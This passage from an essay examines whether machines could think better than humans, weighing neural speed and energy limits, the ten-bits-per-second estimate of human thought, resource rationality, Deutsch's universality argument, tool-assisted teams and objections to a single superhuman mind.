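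AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the usual comparison of brain and processor speeds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second.

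Slow signals limit how big a brain can usefully be. If any two parts have to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, each signal has 5 milliseconds to arrive. In that time, a signal travels 60 centimetres along the fastest nerve fibres, while light travels 1,500 kilometres. A human brain is much less than 60 centimetres across, but most of its fibres are thin and far slower than the fastest ones. Thicker fibres would be quicker but would take up more room and push everything further apart. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that an elephant's brain is five million times larger than a honeybee's and that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. Natural selection therefore couldn't produce a proportionally better thinker just by adding neurons.

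The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The myth of the Bayesian brain*. It runs on about 20 watts, which comes to about 410 kilocalories a day, or four bananas. A brain twice the size would need twice as much, and a forager in a bad season could not easily have found the extra food.

Researchers disagree about how much more a brain could do with the same energy. By a law of physics called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements of blowfly vision in which one bit took 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 17 million times the minimum. But *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* calculates that the human brain needs at least 2.37 watts for work that takes it about 3, which would make it 79% as efficient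 as possible.

These estimates must be measuring different things. A minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or more than nine billion per neuron, whereas measured neurons carry at most hundreds of bits per second. The 79% figure therefore seems to include a lot of electrical detail that nobody has shown to matter for thought. The brain may use fairly close to the minimum energy needed to send signals along its existing wiring, as *Brain Efficiency* estimated, and still use far more than the minimum some other system would need for the same thinking.

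The birth canal is the most popular example of an arbitrary limit on the brain, but most of the brain's growth comes after birth. A newborn's brain weighs about 370 grams and an adult's about 1,350. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the birth canal doesn't determine even the newborn's size, and that birth comes when the baby starts to need more energy than the mother can supply. They calculated that a pelvis only about three centimetres wider would let through a baby whose brain was as far along in its growth as a newborn chimpanzee's. If they are right, the limit attributed to the birth canal is partly another limit on energy.

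### Clock speed and thinking speed

No AI system thinks ten million times as fast as a person, although that is the ratio of two billion to 200. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why, using figures for Nvidia's AI chips of the early 2020s. The clock on such a chip ticks about once a nanosecond. Fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Because of these and other delays, the chip needs about 100 microseconds to do one large matrix multiplication efficiently.

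A typical language model has about 100 layers, which run one after another, and each layer needs at least two such multiplications. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens per second. In those 20 milliseconds, the chip runs 28 million cycles, at 1.41 billion per second, while a neuron at its peak rate could fire four times.

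The essay concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. That conclusion is now out of date. In 2025 the chip company Cerebras reported more than 2,500 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters, largely by keeping the parameters in on-chip memory. Even 50 tokens per second is at least 20 words per second, while a fast typist types two.

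The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that physics would allow machines to think 10,000 times faster, so slow chips don't refute that claim. One reply to the essay on clock speeds estimates that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection might run a model the size of GPT-3.5 about a million times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one chip. Nobody has built such hardware, and the essay's defender answered that signals would take too long to cross so much silicon and that each layer would still have to wait for the one before it.

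Tokens per second don't measure thinking either, because a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance. In their 1990 game, Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find what Tinsley had already seen. A fairer measure is the time needed to reach an answer of a given quality, which varies enormously by task.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured human speed differently. They estimated how much information passes through a whole person, from the senses to deliberate action. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit to a character, that gives

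2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The figure of one bit per character comes from Shannon's letter-guessing experiments, whereas a random character carries 4.8 bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, since that doesn't change the text.

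They made similar calculations for many other activities.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of 2⁶⁵ positions in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | one of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
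| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | about half a second of viewing | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more information than people use. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio of sensory input to what people use at about 100 million.

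### Disputes about the count

In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister argues that typists' slow fingers don't explain the limit, because people take in information at about the same rate without moving much. In the record blindfolded solve of a Rubik's Cube, the solver spent 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and a little over seven turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, the turning should have taken much longer than the looking.

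Deciding what the estimate should leave out is harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a brain-implant company, roughly estimates that describing the body's posture takes 465 bits per second. This assumes that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, recorded ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10).

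That calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, which is like counting a full 4.8 bits for each letter of English, as if the letters were random. People's joints move together in predictable ways, so the true figure for posture is lower, though probably well above ten. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks and calls the argument "pretty airtight".

Even for conscious tasks, the estimated rate depends on the unit. Spoken language carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count sounds and about 13 if they count words, according to studies cited in *What Needs to be Known* (2025). Zheng and Meister include the higher figure in their survey but note that it still contains much of the redundancy of language. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain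 a display was and how long people saw it. They estimated the capacity to select what to attend to at only 3 to 4 bits per second. The estimates range from about 3 to 50 bits per second, and 10 is a reasonable round number for that range.

The comparison with the senses is weaker, because the figure for the eye includes redundancy that the figure for typing leaves out. Uncompressed high-definition video, with two million pixels of 24 bits each and 30 frames a second, takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, almost the same as the eye. Streaming such video takes only about 5 million, according to The New York Times, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are very similar and viewers don't notice that some detail has been removed. If the signal from the cones is similarly repetitive, redundancy would account for a factor of about 300 in Zheng and Meister's ratio, leaving a factor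 of more than 300,000 to explain.

Other estimates give a smaller gap. *The restless brain* puts the flow at 10¹⁰ bits per second on the retina, 10⁶ leaving the eye and 10⁴ reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex, with awareness at 100 or less. On these figures, the cortex receives only about a hundred times as much information as people are aware of. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 100 million bits per second, a hundred times the figure in *The restless brain*. The estimates differ too much for the exact ratio to be reliable.

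Jiang (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*. All these estimates come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, and they count only the choices that affect the result, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the outside world. A skilled solver turning a Rubik's cube, for example, makes a few decisions a second, while the muscles, the sense of touch and the cube itself handle much of the fine detail. Nobody has yet found a faster stream, but Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly in the belief that one exists and that electrodes could release it. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through them at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not co-write their paper, told Scientific American that he also thinks conscious thought has a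 built-in speed limit.

### One thing at a time

Bits measure how many alternatives a choice excludes, not how hard the choice is. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, picking one conveys at most five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a question with a one-bit answer, yet it stayed open from 1859 until Alpöge and Claude's proof in November 2026. Producing a million bits per second therefore doesn't make a machine more intelligent, and the low human figure is weak evidence of a low level of thought.

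The finding that people do their demanding thinking one step at a time matters more for the argument from limits. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although anyone who could examine thousands at once would have a huge advantage. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions by monkeys, and an early image-recognition network needed only 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies.

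Zheng and Meister suggest that human thinking may follow one path at a time because it inherited this limit from the first nervous systems, which steered an animal towards food. An animal can be in only one place and go only one way at a time. Jiang reports a similar idea about timing. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms have nearly the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suspects that muscles determine these frequencies, since the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals.

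Both ideas are speculative. If either is right, this limit exists because the brain evolved to control one body, which is the kind of accident that step 2 requires. A company, by contrast, can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. The copies still have to combine their results, but the agents that raised the kissing-number record in 11 dimensions did this by building on each other's partial solutions.

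Slow intake also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could hold up to 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. People therefore run out of time to learn long before they fill their storage, which is consistent with mathematicians having narrow specialities.

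This calculation assumes that unconscious learning adds very little. Zheng and Meister defend it with experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to learning log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This argument works for a simple statistic of the visual world, but is less convincing for skills like riding a bicycle or playing the violin, which people practise for years and can't fully put into words.

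### The first species to get there

Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, a question session on Reddit, described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought humans filled this role because they got there first. The reasoning is that intelligence rose gradually among human ancestors until it was just sufficient for civilization, after which culture changed much faster than genes. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, which gave natural selection little time to raise intelligence further. People alive now should therefore be close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, and it would be a strange coincidence if biology allowed nothing higher.

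The timing fits less well than this suggests. People with brains about as large as ours lived well over 100,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Perhaps those people were already intelligent enough to farm but lacked a stable climate, a large population or the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations. If so, intelligence had plenty of time to rise above the minimum before civilization began, or to reach a level where the disadvantages of any further increase outweighed the benefits. Brains stopped growing during this period and may even have shrunk a little, which looks more like levelling off than growth that was cut short.

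But a levelling-off among foragers shows only that the benefits of bigger brains no longer outweighed the drawbacks under those conditions. Bigger or better brains may still have been possible. Bostrom's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that evolution was heading for the best possible mind and has reached it. But it doesn't show how far the maximum lies above the minimum. The two could be fairly close without any coincidence if the drawbacks of bigger brains rose sharply just past the human level.

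### Differences among people

People differ a great deal in ability, although their brains use about the same amount of power and the same kinds of cells. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores, so brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Since some brains do much better than others with nearly the same resources, slow neurons and small skulls can't explain why the average person is less able than the best.

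This shows that thinking can be better than the average person's, but the argument from limits holds only if it can also be better than the best person's. The distribution of intelligence test scores can't settle that, because test makers scale the scores to fit a bell curve, which would hide any bunching near a natural ceiling.

Thousands of genetic variants affect test scores, nearly all of them by a tiny amount, so everyone has a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu used this to estimate what a person with all the favourable versions would be like. If there were 10,000 variants with equal effects, and each person had an even chance of getting the favourable version of each, the average person would have 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above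 average, while the highest of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above.

A hundred is not a believable forecast, because it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed. Sometimes they do keep adding up for a long time. Breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896 and raised the content from about 5% to more than 20%, well outside the range of the original plants. Chickens bred for fast growth also grow far faster than their ancestors did, and many have trouble walking. Hsu's argument makes it likely that some possible human brains would outperform every actual one, but it can't show what else would go wrong in them.

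### Trade-offs and three ways round them

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that improvements in one respect usually bring losses in another. Some of these trade-offs occur within a single task. Stimulants can help people who concentrate poorly but worsen performance in people who already concentrate well, so more stimulation is better only up to a point. Other trade-offs occur between tasks. The standard example is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. He could recall long lists years later, but he had trouble recognising faces, and he struggled to follow the point of a story because every word called up a vivid image.

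This evidence suggests only that strengthening one function of an adult brain tends to disrupt others. One man's extraordinary memory doesn't show that good memory generally harms understanding, and people with larger working memories tend, if anything, to reason better. Drugs also act on a brain that has already developed, so their effects don't show what a differently designed brain could do.

Two years earlier, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had considered the same puzzle in *The Wisdom of Nature*, asking why evolution hasn't already made a change if it would really be an improvement. They saw three kinds of good answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, as they have for people who can now easily get more food. Evolution may have favoured something other than what people want, since genes spread by producing descendants, and being good at proving theorems doesn't reliably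 lead to more of them. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change at all, because it works by small steps, each of which has to survive, and can use only materials that cells can make. In vertebrate eyes, for instance, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. In octopus eyes the fibres run behind those cells, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from one arrangement to the other.

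Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about drugs and genetic changes for people, but their answers apply better to machines. An engineer can use metal and light, draw thousands of watts and redesign the whole system at once. Such a system still has trade-offs. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a language model with fewer layers responds sooner but gives worse answers. The trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe are good evidence that a human brain would be difficult to improve, but much weaker evidence about a system with different materials and a different energy budget.

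### When errors save effort

Resource rationality applies the idea of a trade-off to reasoning itself. According to this theory, people should choose the way of thinking that maximises

expected benefit − cost of thinking,

where the cost includes time, effort and whatever else they could have been doing. Computer scientists call the choice rational meta-reasoning, because it means reasoning about how to reason. Some well-known errors then look like sensible savings.

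Anchoring is a good example. When Americans have to guess the year in which George Washington became president, many start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work upwards. They tend to stop before they reach the correct year, 1789. In a 2018 model by Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, people improve such a guess through a series of small adjustments. Each adjustment takes time and reduces the likely error by less than the one before.

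Suppose a guess starts 16 years out and each adjustment halves the error. The guesser loses one point for each year of error and three points for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces the penalty for error by eight points, the second by four and the third by only two, so the best choice is to stop after two, with a guess that is still four years too close to the anchor. If the penalty is five points per year of error instead, the reductions are 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. The best choice is then to make four adjustments, which leave an error of one year.

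Lieder and colleagues tested this prediction by varying the penalty for taking time and the penalty for error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had started from their own guess or from a number the experimenters supplied. This result supports the theory well, because carelessness alone wouldn't produce such a consistent response to both penalties.

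The model does less well with the most famous demonstration of anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. The participants then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The model can explain why people stopped adjusting early once the comparison had made them think of the number first. But under the model, paying people for accuracy should have reduced the effect, at least if they knew which way to adjust, and it did not.

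Perception provides the best evidence that people can come close to the ideal. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. If the typical error is 3 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch, the variances are 9 and 16. Sight should then get 16/25 of the weight and touch 9/25, and the typical error of the combination is √(9 × 16 / 25), or 2.4 millimetres, which is smaller than for either sense alone. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and used the results to predict people's judgements with both, and the predictions were very close. When the image was noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the right amount.

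Results like this encouraged many researchers to treat the whole brain as a nearly ideal statistician. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence in 2018 and disagreed, listing many perceptual tasks in which people fall short of the optimum. For example, when one of two answers is right much more often than the other, people favour it less than they should. People also misjudge how confident to be, and don't always combine their senses as well as Ernst and Banks's participants did. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and look for models that explain both the successes and the failures.

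An advocate of resource rationality can reply that these shortfalls save effort too. But someone who can freely choose how to weigh effort against accuracy can make almost any error look like the best policy. The anchoring experiments avoided this by setting the trade-off in advance, and few of the errors on Rahnev and Denison's list have been tested this way. It would be surprising if all of them saved enough effort to justify the lost accuracy.

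Any reasoner has to take some shortcuts. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that exact probabilistic reasoning would take far more energy and time than the brain has. Weighing sight against touch takes only a weighted average. But keeping track of how 50 yes-or-no facts might depend on each other can mean assigning probabilities to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion, and every extra fact doubles the number. This limit comes from the task, so a computer soon has to approximate too, though it can do so more closely than a person.

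### The same rule with a looser budget

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits. People have little time to learn, a fixed amount of computing power in one brain, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. He regards skills such as breaking a problem into parts as good ways of thinking within these limits. Machines face different limits, so the best ways for them to think can be different too.

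The Rubik's cube shows how much a good method for people can differ from the shortest solution. Researchers have used computers to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, but finding such short solutions takes very large tables or a lot of searching. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves. They break the problem into stages, such as finishing one side first, and a short booklet can explain them. These methods are excellent for someone who has to solve the cube from memory, even though they take more than twice as many moves as necessary.

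Something similar may explain why Go players find some of the programs' moves alien. Players look for the purpose of a move, such as protecting a group of stones. Griffiths argues that players need such intermediate goals only because they can't calculate far enough ahead. A program with enough computing power can choose a move for a small expected advantage much later, so the move may have no simpler purpose.

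The anchoring example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine uses the same rule as the person and also loses one point per year of error, but loses only a thousandth as many points for each adjustment. Its best stopping point is then 12 adjustments instead of two, and the error falls from four years to about a day and a half. Like the shopper who rounds her prices, both the person and the machine stopped at the right point given how much effort each adjustment took them. Resource rationality even helps the argument from limits, because it identifies a cause of the errors that a machine can lack.

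Looser limits can also leave a machine worse at learning from few examples. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and a human life lasts less than a million hours. These limits may be why people learn so much from so little. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to a person talking without a break for over 5,000 years. Developers could usually get better results by adding data, so they had less reason to make their systems learn efficiently. Adding data works where it is plentiful or where a program can generate its own by playing games. In particle physics and cosmology, two fields that Griffiths mentions, data is scarce however much computing power is available, so a machine would need some of people's ability to learn from few examples.

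## Whether the cases add up to intelligence above the human level

Machines now beat the best people at Go, predict text better than anyone and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These cases don't show that any mind could be more intelligent than people in general. Some critics believe that people can already understand whatever any mind could, so a machine could only reach the same understanding sooner. Others think machines should be compared with people who have computers and colleagues, or doubt that a single mind could be better than people all round.

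### Can people already understand anything?

The best-known argument for universality comes from David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing. Any computer that can perform a certain small set of basic operations can imitate any other computer step by step, given enough memory. A laptop with enough memory can therefore finish any calculation that a supercomputer can, though it might take centuries. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) treats all thinking as computation. He concludes that human brains can think anything that could be thought by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about any subject as people do. He argues that the two would differ only in speed and memory, and he expects technology to even out both.

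The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's answer from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lacked something that no computer could supply, part of the world would be beyond human explanation, and he thinks believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the supernatural.

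That last step needs more support, because something could be beyond every person without being supernatural, just as quantum theory is beyond every chimpanzee. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people, unlike chimpanzees, have no such limit, and the fact about computers doesn't provide one. A laptop with an empty disk can't play chess, even though it could run any chess program. Choi measures intelligence by comparing the number of independent answers a system can give with the length of the system's full description. On this measure, a universal computer with no program scores zero.

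Deutsch accepts the distinction between a brain and the program it runs. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if its neurons were suitably changed. If he is right, the important difference between people and apes is in the program. Two equally universal brains could then run minds as different as an ape's and a person's, so the universality of brains is a poor reason to think that no mind could be far better than a human one.

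Deutsch's answer is that the human program is universal too. On this view, a mind that can create explanations has nothing to gain except speed and memory. That might be true, but it is hard to test, because nobody could produce an example of an idea that people can't understand. In the 2011 book, Deutsch called part of this view a guess, namely that every thinking machine would be the same kind of general-purpose explainer as a person.

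### One token by hand

Even if people could understand anything eventually, they might not have the time. Choi gives about 10¹² parameters as the size of a large language model. For each token, a model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses, and many models use only some of their parameters at a time. A trillion operations per token is therefore a reasonable round figure. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a person who did one operation a second without ever stopping would need

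10¹² ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32,000 years

to produce a single token, which is often less than a word. To finish today, the person would have had to start before the last ice age reached its peak. Even with only one slip in every 10,000 operations, the calculation would contain 100 million mistakes. A model does the same work in a fraction of a second.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes a similar point about ants. If an ant could live for billions of years and fill whole galaxies with its notes, it might eventually make sense of human society, but no real ant will ever get the chance. Gwern adds that the understanding would end up in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

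Deutsch would say that a computer can do the operations for us. But getting a computer's answer isn't the same as understanding it. One participant in the online discussion imagines computing an enormous number with an endless notebook and still having nothing to say about the result. Another thinks he could have learned, as a small child, to manipulate the symbols used in semiconductor physics without knowing why he was doing it.

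Tools can still extend understanding. A meteorologist can understand a storm with the help of a computer model without following each calculation, because a few familiar ideas, such as a front or a pressure gradient, summarise what matters. When nobody can find a short summary, the person has an answer but not an explanation, as is still largely the case with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

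Deutsch also expects people to speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes machines fast. That may happen one day, but in expecting it he already accepts the conclusion of the argument from limits, that performance above today's human level is possible. He disputes that only machines would keep the advantage. Machines would probably have it first, because a program can run on a new chip as soon as the chip is ready, and nobody knows how to move a person's thinking onto one.

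### Which people are universal?

If universality is all or nothing, we should be able to say who has it. Patel pressed Deutsch on this point, citing a survey in which 21–24% of American adults fell into the lowest level of literacy. People at that level can't reliably do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing, or invent it.

Deutsch replied that brain damage can make such things impossible, but that a problem affecting a quarter of the population can't be a hardware problem. He compared these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When his own relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. In his view, someone who can't read a driving licence has in effect grown up in a different intellectual culture, and could learn ours given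 enough reason.

Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when people take the test twice on different days. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins share. That is possible, but shared genes are a simpler explanation, because his requires many unrelated parents to react in the same way to something that no researcher has identified. Deutsch can still say that genes might affect the mind's initial software, which a person could later change.

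Whether these differences are in hardware or software matters little for the argument from limits. If every healthy adult is universal, then a universal mind may never learn to add up a deposit slip, and we can predict hardly anything about what a mind will achieve from the fact that it is universal. If only some adults are universal, then the boundary separates some humans from others, and Deutsch would have to explain why there is no further boundary above it. If universality comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than any person.

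Deutsch's own account of prehistory implies that universal minds, despite their unlimited potential, can go thousands of generations with almost no progress. He thinks that human ancestors could already create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, but that in a typical generation nobody invented anything, because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

### When more of the same is enough

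A difference in speed can have the same effect as a difference in kind. No single person will ever solve a problem that takes a hundred years of continuous thought, even if each step is easy to understand. A mind that works the same way but a thousand times faster would solve it in a little over five weeks. Deutsch made a similar concession when he told Patel that some route-planning problems would take people longer than the age of the universe.

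In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) borrows Vernor Vinge's example that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that faster chips alone will produce a superintelligence. But Deutsch can't use it, because he believes that people, unlike dogs, could understand anything with enough time. If he is right, a machine with a human kind of understanding would benefit enormously from extra speed. His view is therefore a reason to expect a large gap between people and a fast machine, even if it rules out thoughts that people could never follow.

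### What tools remove and what they leave

People usually use paper to multiply twenty-digit numbers, so tests of the unaided brain may understate what they can do. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made this the central point of a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is mostly in our civilization rather than in our brains ("We are our tools"), and that our environment, not the brain, currently limits our intelligence.

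In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with teams that have tools, rather than with unaided people, when they make their prediction about election forecasting. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who goes further and says that greater-than-human intelligences already exist and are "all around us", because people working together with their tools advance science in ways that no individual could alone.

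Tools do remove some of the limits that the argument relies on. Paper and disks store more than anyone needs, and calculators make up for people's slow arithmetic. Computers can also help with relating many variables. Halford's academics couldn't grasp a five-way interaction at a glance, but a researcher with measurements of 50 variables can have a computer check every group of five for an interaction. A computer can easily check all 2,118,760 groups.

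But someone first has to decide what to measure and put the data in a table. A historian who half remembers a tax record, a letter and a change in the price of salt can't search for the idea that connects them. She has to hold all three in mind at once and suspect that they belong together. Until recently, no tool could do this. Language models can, at least some of the time, because they work with ordinary text. But they are machines themselves, which makes them a strange example of a tool that keeps people ahead of machines.

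By dividing the work, teams can do things that no one person could, such as building an airliner, but they can't think as one large mind. A team of five has ten pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, a team of 50 has 1,225, and a team of 500 has 124,750. Conversation is also slow. It carries a few dozen bits per second at most, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a single brain.

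Divided equally among eight billion people, the trillion operations for one token come to 125 each, or about two minutes' work. But a model's hundred or so layers run one after another, and in every layer people would have to get billions of intermediate results to the right people before anyone could continue. That would take vastly longer than the arithmetic. A milder example is a 1999 chess game in which more than 50,000 people played Garry Kasparov over the internet, choosing their side's moves by vote. They lost, even though they had expert advice and computers to help them.

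Chollet's claim about the environment has better support than his claim about tools. Sotala describes a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experience makes people good at forecasting the weather, judging livestock or playing chess, but helps stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists much less. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and can practise the same task thousands of times. A parole officer may wait years to find out, and never learns what a prisoner who stayed in jail would have done. A cleverer parole officer would have the same problem, and a machine would have some of it too, although it could study the records of a million prisoners, while an officer might see a few thousand in a career.

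### When the tool does the thinking

The comparison with people and their tools has another weakness, because machines can use tools as well. A language model can run a calculator, search a library or write a program, usually faster than a person can. It has also learned from far more writing than anyone could read. If most human intelligence is outside our brains, much of it is available to machines too.

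As tools improve, it also becomes less clear that the person deserves the credit. For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a person working with a program could beat a program alone. According to Gwern, by 2018 adding a person no longer helped. The same may be happening in mathematics. Levent Alpöge contributed a great deal to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people contributed little to Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

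In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that we can think of aeroplanes and smartphones as "mere tools" only because we can still do so much that they can't. He asks what would happen if devices did everything important much better than we do. People might still own a company whose machines made every decision, but we could learn little about human intelligence from its success.

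For now, comparing AI with well-equipped teams is fair, and it sets a much higher standard than comparing it with an unaided brain. It is the right comparison for judging whether a machine could outcompete a government or a university. But people's need for all this equipment is evidence that human brains are not near the limit of intelligence.

### Many victories and one mind

Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, and nobody thinks they are intelligent. Machines could keep winning at one task after another without any of them becoming a superior mind. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gives a popular version of this objection. Kelly thinks it is wrong to picture intelligence as a ladder with insects near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to climb past them. A squirrel can remember for years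 where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't put squirrels above people.

Kelly expects machines to beat us at many kinds of thinking, but expects no single machine to beat us at all of them. He compares this with physical strength. After 200 years of industry, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no one machine can do everything an average person's body can. He attributes this to an engineering rule that no design can be the best at everything, because each improvement makes something else worse.

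Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, state the objection more carefully. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of these and no correct way to list or weight them, so any single score for overall intelligence is partly arbitrary. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

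A small example shows when the choice of weights matters. Suppose that people score 10 on each of two abilities, while a machine scores 30 on one and 6 on the other. If the machine's better ability has weight *w* and the other has weight 1 − *w*, the machine's total is

30*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

which is higher than 10 whenever *w* is more than 1/6. Someone who cares mostly about the second ability can reasonably rank people first. But if the machine's lower score rises from 6 to 11, it comes out ahead with any weights at all. Having many dimensions makes minds hard to compare only when each is better at something. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids the problem, because it requires a mind to be far ahead in virtually all domains and doesn't need a total score.

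This definition is very demanding, though. If a machine had a 90% chance of beating the best people at each of a hundred tasks, and its chances on different tasks were independent, it would beat them at all hundred only about once in 38,000 tries. A long list of machine victories is therefore weak evidence that one machine will win everywhere. In practice the chances aren't independent, since training that improves a model at one task often improves it at others. Researchers would have to measure how strongly a machine's abilities correlate, and the correlation found in people may not hold for machines.

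### Can IQ go on rising?

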